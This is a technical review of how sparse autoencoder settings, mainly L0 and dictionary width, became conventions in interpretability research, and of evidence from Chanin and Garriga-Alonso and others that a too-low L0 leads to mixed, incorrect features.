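In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of three SAEs trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active in each SAE. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) compared this with a rule of thumb he had seen before, "20-100 for most models", but did not say where he had seen it.

Bloom replied in a comment, "We were saying this", and then gave several reasons to doubt the rule. The true L0 might be very high. Weakly active latents might raise the count while adding little to the reconstruction, in which case a high L0 would do no harm. The right value might also depend on model size, text length or something else nobody was considering. He proposed a thorough study of what changed when researchers removed weakly active latents after training. Until then, he wrote, people should be careful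 "not to cargo-cult the stat", meaning not to copy the number without a reason. He thought the danger was small because the discussion was already public.

The range looks like a description of common practice, since it fits the SAEs that people had recently trained. Bloom's GPT-2 set ran from 12 to 71, and Anthropic's suggested coefficient gave 33 to 70 on its small models. Neither Burget nor Bloom offered evidence that latents get worse outside the range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since argued that commonly used values are too low.

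### SAEs for every layer

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity count separately. They cover every layer of the two- and nine-billion-parameter models.

The dictionary widths are powers of two, from 16,384 to 1,048,576. They are not scaled to the size of the model, so the expansion factor varies between models. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 7.1 per dimension in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one. For sparsity, Lieberum and colleagues tried a range of penalty coefficients at each location and published several of the resulting SAEs. They note that researchers have no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, so it makes sense to offer users a choice.

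In October 2024, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) introduced 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They had 8 or 32 latents per activation dimension, and all used $k = 50$. These TopK SAEs matched or improved on the reconstruction of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, while lowering L0 from around 150 to 50. This comparison is a reason to prefer TopK to the L1 penalty, but it doesn't show that 50 is a better $k$ than 30 or 100.

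He and colleagues also used targets for how often latents should fire. They considered it satisfactory if about 10% of latents stayed silent over 100,000 tokens, and aimed for fewer than 2% to fire on more than one token in ten. They say they found the 10% figure empirically.

Reconstruction figures from different releases are hard to compare. Bloom reports explained variance and the language model's loss for GPT-2 small, but only loss for Gemma 2B. He and colleagues calculate explained variance by dividing the squared error by the squared length of the activation, instead of by its squared distance from the mean. If the mean activation is far from zero, this formula gives a higher explained variance for the same error.

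Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December 2025, covering five sizes of Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) largely kept the training method from the original Gemma Scope, including the learning rate, batch size and range of widths. For sparsity, the main change was to choose a target L0 in advance and use the squared penalty that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had described, up to a scaling factor. The targets for single-layer SAEs are 10, 50, 100 and 150. McDougall and colleagues do not explain why they chose these round numbers, and they repeat the earlier remark that there is no consensus on how to measure quality.

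They also added a penalty on latents that fire very often. An aggressive version removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. So the highest firing rate a latent may have now also depends on a choice by the people who train the dictionary.

Individuals also publish complete sets of SAEs. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, a 2026 hobby release for a small open model, uses a $k$ of 50 and 32 latents per dimension at all 30 layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs at many settings for SAEBench, their test suite. The table compares these releases with the SAEs that Anthropic and OpenAI trained on their own models. He and colleagues list the widths of those SAEs.

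| Date | SAEs | Width and expansion factor | L0 and reconstruction | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Bloom, GPT-2 small | 24,576 (32) | L0 12–71; explained variance 91–99% | Faster training; right L0 "unclear" |
| May 2024 | Bloom, Gemma 2B | 16,384 (8) | L0 52–54; loss recovered 95.3–99.1% | Quick release to unblock others; Anthropic's April methods |
| May 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | L0 under 300 | Applying the method to a larger model |
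| June 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million | L0 equal to a chosen $k$ | TopK needs no tuning of a penalty |
| July 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 16,384 to 1 million (from 4.6) | Several L0 values at each location | Sharing the cost of training |
| October 2024 | He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and 131,072 (8 and 32) | $k=50$; loss rises by 0.162 at layer 15 with the wider SAE | Less redundant training; TopK beat the L1 penalty |
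| March 2025 | Karvonen and colleagues, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | L0 about 20–640 | Comparing settings and SAE types |
| December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues, Gemma 3 | 16,384 to 1 million | Target L0 10, 50, 100 or 150 | Circuit analysis; method mostly kept from 2024 |
| 2026 | *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* | 18,432 (32) | $k=50$; mean explained variance 94.9% | Same settings make layers comparable |

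### How one SAE became "canonical"

A user of Gemma Scope has to pick one SAE from several with the same width and location. To simplify this choice, Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2b-pt-mlp* defines the "canonical" SAE as the one whose average L0 is closest to 100, and Google says it expects these SAEs to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". The exact list is in the 22 October 2024 version of a file in SAELens, a popular open-source library for training and loading SAEs.

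Among the SAEs that Google provides for a given part of Gemma 2 2B and a given width, the canonical one is chosen only by how close its average L0 is to 100, not by examining its latents. For the MLP in layer 22, at a width of 16,384, the average L0 values are 24, 51, 121, 290 and 624, and the canonical SAE is the one with 121. For the widest dictionary on the residual stream at layer 12, the file listing in Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* includes values of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207, and Neuronpedia's *12-GEMMASCOPE-RES-1M* page displays the SAE with 107.

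For Gemma Scope 2, Google suggests an L0 roughly half of what it suggested for the earlier release. In the model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google divides the SAEs into "small", "medium" and "large" L0 and generally recommends medium, which means 30 to 60, with a width of 64,000 or 256,000. Google again says this is useful for most tasks, but adds that the best choice might vary with the use.

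The published evaluation does not show that a lower L0 is right for the new SAEs, though it might be, since the models and parts of the training method had changed. McDougall and colleagues found that on Gemma 3 1B, SAEs with higher L0 reconstructed better and that L0 had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. On those two measures alone, a user would have no reason to choose a medium L0 over a large one.

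The canonical SAEs have become standard objects of study. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) analyzes the latents of one from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses another as a reference for a different method, which divides activations into regions around examples. At the best setting, about one region in five had a strong counterpart among the SAE's latents. That proportion depends partly on the choice of an L0 near 100, because an SAE with a different L0 would have somewhat different latents.

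A researcher who downloads an SAE may not be running it at its published L0. The Llama Scope SAEs, from He and colleagues, were trained with TopK on rescaled activations and then converted to use a fixed threshold. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that the version of SAELens used in the study did not apply the stored threshold or the rescaling automatically, so the researchers wrote code to do both, with a threshold of 0.3555. Without a threshold, every latent with a positive value counts as active, and L0 can end up well above 50.

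### Defaults and examples in SAELens

A researcher who trains a new SAE often begins with a library's example code. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, gives a default $k$ of 100 for both TopK and BatchTopK, regardless of the model. For GPT-2 small, 100 active latents is 13% of the number of dimensions, while for Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, it is 2.4%. The guide's examples all use 16,384 latents for activations with 1,024 dimensions, or 16 per dimension.

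The guide's main example for an L1 penalty uses a coefficient of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005. The penalty ramps up over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate decays over the last 20%. All four settings match those Anthropic recommended in April 2024, so Anthropic's notes are probably the source, although Decode Research does not name one.

For JumpReLU, Decode Research explicitly recommends several settings "to match Anthropic's setup". These settings come from the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which describes changes to the team's training. The team wrote that it had not "extensively ablated all the decisions", meaning that it had not thoroughly tested the effect of removing or varying each one. It hoped the description would be a useful starting point for other groups, and asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a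 lab meeting.

| Setting for JumpReLU training | Anthropic, January 2025 | SAELens example |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the sparsity penalty | 4 | 4 |
| Window for estimating threshold gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Initial threshold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Penalty on inactive latents, to prevent dead ones | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Ramp-up of the sparsity penalty | All of training | All of training |
| Decay of the learning rate | Last 20% | Last 20% |
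| Sparsity coefficient | Around 10; default 20 | 5 |

The only mismatch is in the coefficient that controls L0. The guide sets it to 5, as in its examples for the L1 penalty and other types of SAE, but the same coefficient has different effects in different penalties. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 and a direction of length one. With a coefficient of 5, the L1 penalty is 20, while the JumpReLU penalties are about 5 because they barely increase once an activation is moderately large. Someone who switches SAE types but keeps the coefficient at 5 will therefore change the sparsity unintentionally.

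Decode Research warns that the default settings may not be optimal for real SAEs. Its library's guide suggests that new users start by copying the settings of a released SAE, and links to one of Bloom's Gemma 2B SAEs as an example. Bloom made that release quickly, using a published Anthropic recipe that had untested parts, and he considered the SAEs under-trained. His warning about them is on their model card, but the guide doesn't repeat it.

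### The range that benchmarks use

Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. Their summary of the update refers to "the typically used L0 range of 20-200". The upper end is twice that of the rule Burget had recalled ten months earlier, and both describe what researchers do. The benchmark's own SAEs go up to an L0 of about 640, so its designers also tested values above the usual range.

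A benchmark can still reinforce a range of L0 values through the way it summarizes results. Karvonen and colleagues average over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 to show how scores change with width. Their main comparison of SAE types also uses the usual range. A developer who wants a new type of SAE to do well in such a comparison has an incentive to tune it for those values.

The benchmark was meant to help people choose settings. In the original release, Karvonen and colleagues said that no single configuration was ideal and that the best SAE depended on the task. In the update, they suggested that an L0 of 50 to 150 might work well across many tasks for a large Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smaller ones also reconstruct the activation. They called for further work on this suggestion.

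### How the values reached other kinds of research

By 2026 many researchers were using SAEs to study something else, such as false statements or safety training, and they usually kept the settings of the SAEs they downloaded. *HalluSAE* (2026), a study of how to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), uses Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs have 36.6 latents per dimension and an average L0 between 25 and 42, depending on the layer. The canonical SAEs from the same collection have an L0 closer to 100. Two studies can therefore both report using Gemma Scope on the same model while one has two to four times as many latents active.

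*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines how a model's safety behavior depends on the language of the conversation. It uses Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B have average L0 values of about 69 and 65. The study deliberately follows the evaluation of the reference SAEs and, citing earlier work, reports the same three measures: L0, explained variance and loss recovered. On text similar to the training data, the Llama SAEs recover 98.3% of the loss but explain only 77.6% of the variance. Researchers copy the choice of measures as well as the settings, and for these SAEs that choice greatly affects how complete the reconstruction seems.

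Some researchers do vary a setting. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which looks for latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions, uses Gemma Scope 2 at two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in two layers of each model. Varying the width is easy because the release includes both, but the test is limited to widths that Google chose to train.

The values have spread to SAEs for vision-language models, which build on existing language models. In OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, the SAEs for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B have a $k$ of 50 and 32,768 latents, the same as the narrower Llama Scope SAEs. Those for PaliGemma 2 have 16,384 latents, like the Gemma Scope SAEs for the related language model. OX-PIXL compares each new SAE with its counterpart for the language model, so the match is almost certainly deliberate. If the widths differed, it would be hard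 to tell whether a new latent came from the training on images or from the larger dictionary.

A match between numbers is weaker evidence when no such comparison is involved. The SmolLM2 suite has the same $k$ as Llama Scope and the same expansion factor as Bloom's GPT-2 set, but *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* gives no reason for either number and does not say the suite was modelled on those releases. Bussmann and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 latents, the same number as Bloom's dictionaries. They may have copied the figure or chosen 32 latents per dimension independently. Likewise, 100 is both the default $k$ in SAELens and the L0 that defines a canonical SAE, but neither Decode Research nor Google links the two.

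### What shared settings save

The first practical reason for shared settings is the computing power and storage needed to train dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Few universities could repeat that. Google published the resulting dictionaries, so others could study every layer of a capable model without training their own.

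The cost argument for reusing released SAEs is strongest for whole collections and large models. A single SAE is much cheaper to train. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, which could process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day once the activations are on disk. Bloom estimated that his older 20-hour runs on GPT-2 small cost about $10 each. At the same rate, a three-hour run costs $1.50, and ten runs with different L1 coefficients cost $15. Cost can explain why people reuse SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but it is a poor reason not to vary the settings on a small model.

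The effort of training SAEs doesn't explain why a Gemma Scope user would look only at the canonical one. Google has already trained the alternatives, so trying another L0 only requires downloading another SAE and repeating the analysis.

Shared settings also make results easier to compare. If two groups use the same SAE, latent 5,000 is the same latent for both, and each can check the other's interpretation of it on Neuronpedia. Groups that develop new types of SAE need to test them at the same L0 and width for a difference in reconstruction error to be informative.

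The setting that stays constant across layers determines what can be compared between them. Bloom kept the L1 coefficient constant across the layers of GPT-2 small, and L0 varied sixfold. The SmolLM2 suite uses the same $k$ in every layer, so each layer averages between 43 and 50 latents per token, but explained variance ranges from 87.3% in the last layer to 98.9% in the twelfth. If later layers have more active features, a fixed $k$ leaves more of them out. A researcher who finds fewer latents for a concept in the last layer of SmolLM2 can't tell from this suite alone whether the model represents the concept less there or the SAE had too few latents per token to capture it.

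## The number of active latents per token

Released SAEs often have an L0 below 100. In experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, ICML 2026) found that SAEs with too few active latents learned the wrong dictionary. Researchers have defended low L0 values in two ways, neither of which considers this problem. Some say that a token is easier to understand when fewer latents describe it. Others treat L0 as a free choice and say a lower value only makes the reconstruction less accurate.

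### The case for a low L0

An SAE is only useful if people can read its output. A researcher can look up 20 active latents for the token "Canada" one by one, but not 2,000. Sparsity also limits which dictionaries can reconstruct the data. If an SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, almost any large dictionary could reconstruct the data, and nothing in training would favor the model's own features.

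Some evidence suggests that latents become harder to interpret as L0 rises. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents at $k$ values of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Automated interpretability scores for 200 latents from each SAE fell as $k$ grew, both for standard SAEs and for a new type. However, McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect of L0 on such scores for Gemma 3 1B, so the decline may depend on the model or the test.

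Data with known features allow a more direct check. For *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Some features are correlated, and others occur only when a broader one is present (for example, "golden retriever" requires "dog"). The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and measured how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. At higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their feature but fired more often when it was absent. This is a reason to keep L0 low when researchers need to trust that a feature is present when its latent fires.

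A low L0 also discourages latents active on a large share of tokens. Because the firing rates of all latents add up to L0, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. Frequently active latents are hard to describe, and some developers penalise or remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which counts a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, argues that dense latents reflect something real in the model. If so, penalising them removes part of what the SAE should find.

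### What a free choice of L0 assumes

The sparsity–reconstruction curve can lead researchers to think of L0 as a level of detail. On this view, lowering L0 removes the weakest latents and raises the error, but the remaining latents keep their meanings. Any L0 is then acceptable if there are few enough active latents to read and the reconstruction is good enough for the task.

This only works if the dictionary stays the same when L0 changes. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an early test with 20 synthetic features, a true L0 of about 5 and an SAE with 20 latents. One feature tended to co-occur with each of the others. The SAE recovered every feature with $k=5$, but with $k=4$ it lost its separate latent for the co-occurring feature and mixed that feature into all the other latents.

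The post then compares two dictionaries that use four latents per token. The correct dictionary, limited to its four strongest latents, had a mean squared error of 0.53, while the mixed dictionary, trained with $k=4$, had an error of 0.42. At $k=3$ the latents for the ten most common features no longer resembled those features. Setting $k$ too high did less damage at first. Some latents were slightly wrong at $k=6$, but most were not badly wrong until $k=8$.

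### Experiments with five and fifty features

For their ICML paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with an even smaller case of five features on perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2 on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then trained another with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any failure. Training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature, but not of one another's features.

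When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the four latents picked up a negative component of the first feature instead. With no correlation, the latents didn't mix in the first feature. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and at an L0 below 1.7 the latents were so distorted that the researchers could no longer match them to features.

Negative components could be a serious problem in a language model, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative component for "Harry Potter". The latent would respond less strongly to French poetry in a text that mentions Harry Potter, even though the two concepts are unrelated.

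The next experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11, and compared SAEs with 50 latents at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. The researchers built a second SAE from the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, and its error was 4.88. The trained SAE's incorrect dictionary thus had 44% less error than the correct one at the same sparsity, so anyone comparing the two on a sparsity–reconstruction curve would have chosen the incorrect one.

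Starting with too low an L0 can cause errors that remain after the L0 is raised. In another run, the researchers started with an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to 11 over 25,000 training steps, and trained for 5,000 more. Many latents were still wrong at the end, while an SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. This may support Anthropic's recipes, which raise the sparsity penalty gradually during training and so approach the final L0 from above.

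The training loss can explain this difference. When L0 is too high, many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, so training may end at a wrong one, but the loss does not favor it over the right one. When L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary has a lower reconstruction error than the right one.

### Why mixing features lowers the error

The proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso uses two features on perpendicular directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, both of length one. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each token. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and there are no bias terms. The correct dictionary is simply $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$. Now tilt the first latent slightly towards the second feature:

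$$\mathbf{d}_1=\frac{\mathbf{f}_1+\varepsilon\,\mathbf{f}_2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{f}_2$$

Suppose that each feature has strength 1 when present. If only $\mathbf{f}_2$ is present, the second latent still reconstructs it perfectly. If only $\mathbf{f}_1$ is present, the tilted latent fires and adds a little of $\mathbf{f}_2$ by mistake, which gives a squared error of

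$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx\varepsilon^2$$

If both are present, the tilted latent fires again, but now the added $\mathbf{f}_2$ is useful. With the correct dictionary the SAE would miss one feature entirely, for an error of 1. With the tilt, the error is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx 1-2\varepsilon$$

For a small tilt, $\varepsilon^2$ is much smaller than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error rises by 0.01 when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is alone and falls by 0.20 when both features are present. The average error would stay the same only if $\mathbf{f}_1$ occurred alone 20 times as often as the pair. Even then, a smaller tilt would lower the average error, because halving $\varepsilon$ halves the decrease but cuts the increase to a quarter. As long as the two features sometimes occur together, some amount of mixing always lowers the average error.

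The tilt that minimizes the error can be large. In the researchers' example, $\mathbf{f}_1$ occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with $\mathbf{f}_2$ on another 40%. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.40. A latent with three parts $\mathbf{f}_1$ to two parts $\mathbf{f}_2$ reduces this to 0.154, close to the minimum for this kind of tilt.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of perpendicular features. Whenever some tokens have more active features than the number of latents the SAE can activate for them, a small tilt lowers the error. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, which explains why training moved away from it in the five-feature experiment.

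The condition applies to individual tokens, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it in terms of the average. Suppose that each of the two features occurs alone on 20% of tokens and that they occur together on 10%. The true L0 is 0.6, so an SAE with $k=1$ has more active latents than it needs on average. But it can't represent both features when they occur together, so the tilt still improves reconstruction. Matching the true average is not enough for a TopK SAE, because it uses the same $k$ on every token. BatchTopK can use more latents on tokens with many active features and fewer on the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately and expect it to behave like BatchTopK, but their proof suggests that it could do worse.

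The proof also doesn't fully match the experiments. In the proof, the gain depends on the product of two positive strengths, so the tilt is always positive, even if the features are uncorrelated. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The bias terms probably account for the difference. An SAE with a bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. A latent then needs to contain a positive amount of that feature only if the feature is more common than usual when the latent fires, and a negative amount if it is less common.

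### Looking for the right L0 without known features

Cunningham and colleagues had looked for a bend in the reconstruction curve and found none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at the dictionary instead. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should be more similar to one another than if each contained only its own. They therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of the $m$ dictionary directions:

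$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

If two latents for perpendicular features each contain a component of 0.2 along the same third feature, their cosine is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. Pairs of random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so mixing this large would be visible in the cosines if it affected most of the dictionary.

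On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed in roughly the same place when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common ones. Narrow dictionaries mix features for reasons other than L0, but the shift means that one L0 can't be right for every width.

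A dictionary can have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ and still be incorrect. For example, the directions $(\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(\mathbf{f}_1-\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt2$ have a cosine of zero, yet each is an equal mixture of two features. The measure detects mixing only when several latents share a component and the overlaps don't cancel.

### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. They varied L0, with three training runs at each value, calculated $c_{\text{dec}}$, and ran a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks.

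In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 became too low. The bend just before this rise, which they call the elbow, was at an L0 of around 200, and sparse probing scores peaked there. The curve had a clear minimum in Llama, but in Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range above the elbow, with its lowest point somewhere in that range.

Further SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens each, gave similar results. The minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Both types did poorly on sparse probing at low L0. The plotted probing scores for this layer run from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so the latents were still useful at a poorly chosen L0, though they scored a few points lower.

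The researchers compared these results with released SAEs that appear on Neuronpedia and have an L0 listed in SAELens. Most had an L0 below 100, less than half the 200 to 250 that the researchers consider right for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The canonical Gemma Scope SAEs, chosen for an L0 near 100, would also be too sparse by this standard. But the survey covers many models, layers and widths, and the right L0 could be lower for some of them. The researchers' 25-latent experiment suggests that narrower dictionaries need a lower L0.

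### How strong is the evidence for 200?

The experiments with known features show that L0 can change what a dictionary contains. Deriving a specific L0 for a language model from these results requires several more steps.

One problem is deciding which point on the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve indicates the correct L0. In the synthetic data it was the minimum, but in layer 5 of Gemma, probing performance peaked at the elbow, away from the minimum. If researchers choose the elbow because it agrees with probing, that agreement is no longer an independent test of the measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some minima are broad, and recommend using the measure mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, along with probing or another test where possible.

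There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. The researchers projected activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma onto the dictionary directions of an SAE with an L0 of 750, and plotted how often each value occurred. Most values were packed even more tightly around zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a second group of large values had appeared, which suggests more mixing. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. A BatchTopK SAE can't correct both errors because it has one threshold for all latents.

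The researchers tested only a few layers of two small language models, because training SAEs at many L0 values for every layer would have taken too much compute. They also assumed that each feature is a single direction. If some features are circles or other curved shapes, an SAE may need several latents to describe one of them, and the number of active features no longer determines the best L0.

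Some independent evidence comes from *SoftSAE* (2026), which addresses a different question. To test a new type of SAE, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues trained three established types on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and five values of $k$. They measured absorption, in which a general latent does not fire because a more specific one has taken over its role. For example, a latent for words that start with L might not fire on "lion" because the "lion" latent already includes that information. Lower scores are better.

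| $k$ | Explained variance, BatchTopK | Absorption, BatchTopK | Absorption, TopK | Absorption, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.1% | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 85.7% | 0.267 | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 88.2% | 0.116 | 0.159 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 90.4% | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 92.8% | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.110 |

Raising the number of active latents per token from 40 to 160 cut absorption by about three quarters or more in TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, while explained variance for BatchTopK rose by less than five percentage points. Someone looking only at reconstruction would miss this large change in the latents. From 160 to 320, absorption rose sharply for Matryoshka SAEs, hardly changed for BatchTopK and fell slightly for TopK.

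Other tests by Stępień and colleagues favor even higher values. In one, they remove the latents most closely tied to a concept and check whether the model's activations lose that concept while keeping others. All three established types scored best at 320, the highest $k$ tested. The data support Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that 20 or 40 is too low for this layer, but don't show that 200 is best.

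Even at a well-chosen L0, an SAE can be far from correct. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most types of SAE. The true value is 34, but a lower L0 is expected when the dictionary has only a quarter as many latents as there are features. No SAE at any L0 scored above about 0.88 on F1, a combined measure of missed features and false alarms, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. The SAEs that reconstructed best used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, but their latents were among the worst matches for the true features.

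### JumpReLU and the true L0

A training method that finds the right L0 by itself would avoid the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature data, using the method Anthropic described in January 2025, and varied the sparsity coefficient. L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of coefficients.

A likely reason is that JumpReLU training switches off a latent's weakest activations when they reduce the squared error by less than the penalty. In synthetic data, a feature that is present is usually strong, so leaving it out raises the error a lot. Adding an extra latent to the correct ones hardly lowers the error. Any penalty between these two amounts gives the same L0.

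A language model may not have such a gap. If its features range from very strong to barely present, each increase in the penalty will remove a few more of them and L0 will fall smoothly. Google's released JumpReLU SAEs provide no evidence of a preferred value, since their L0 varies widely even within one layer. But Google used a different version of JumpReLU training, so they don't directly test whether Anthropic's version settles near a true L0 in real models.

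At high L0 on layer 12 of Gemma, the probing scores of JumpReLU SAEs fell much less than those of BatchTopK SAEs, and their $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose less. The thresholds of the JumpReLU SAEs also became more varied as L0 increased. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that each latent could stay close to its own best threshold, which would reduce the effect of setting L0 too high. When the right L0 is uncertain, starting high is therefore less risky with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK.

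The researchers also tried to find the correct L0 automatically with BatchTopK. Their program changes L0 slightly, waits 100 training steps, and checks whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ has risen or fallen. It starts with a high L0 because an SAE may never recover from one that was too low, and it is biased towards lower values because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat above the correct L0. The method worked very well on synthetic data, but it needed so much tuning on language models that they consider its usefulness limited.

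*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a different approach, which trains one dictionary at two L0 values at once and adds the losses. The low-L0 loss discourages the arbitrary solutions that appear when too many latents can fire, and the high-L0 loss discourages mixing. With the right balance between the losses, the SAE recovered all 20 synthetic features. A researcher would still have to choose that balance and two L0 values, one below and one above the unknown correct value.

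### Letting L0 vary between tokens

Even a correct average does not determine how many latents each token should get. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that the number should increase with the complexity of the data around each input. A fixed $k$ can also make a latent unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a latent in a TopK SAE can become inactive while the evidence for it remains, because other latents now rank higher. If someone rewords a sentence, a previously active latent may fall just below the cut-off, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the concept.

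BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, but only according to how large the activations are. Stępień and colleagues object that a token with several large activations doesn't always contain many concepts, because the activations may be redundant. Researchers have tried at least three other ways to set the number.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, choose the number of active latents, $k$, based on how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to predict the rating from the last token of each passage. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. A formula converts the predicted complexity into a $k$ between 20 and 320.

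The adaptive SAEs reconstructed activations better than seven other types at the same average L0. On a biomedical passage, the adaptive SAE responded mainly to technical terms, while a TopK SAE with $k=80$ also responded to words such as "been" and "aimed". Yao and colleagues say their method removes the need for extensive tuning, but they chose the limits of 20 and 320 active latents themselves. A passage's rated reading difficulty is also a different quantity from the number of features active on its last token. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, better reconstruction at a given L0 may come from mixing features.

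In SoftSAE, a small network predicts the number of active latents for each input during training. A penalty applies when the average prediction exceeds a target, so the researcher still chooses the average. No input can use more than twice the target. Stępień and colleagues first train with a smooth version of the TopK selection, then switch to the hard version near the end, because gradients can't pass through a hard cut-off. Training on Gemma 2 2B took about six hours, compared with two and a half hours for established types of sparse autoencoder.

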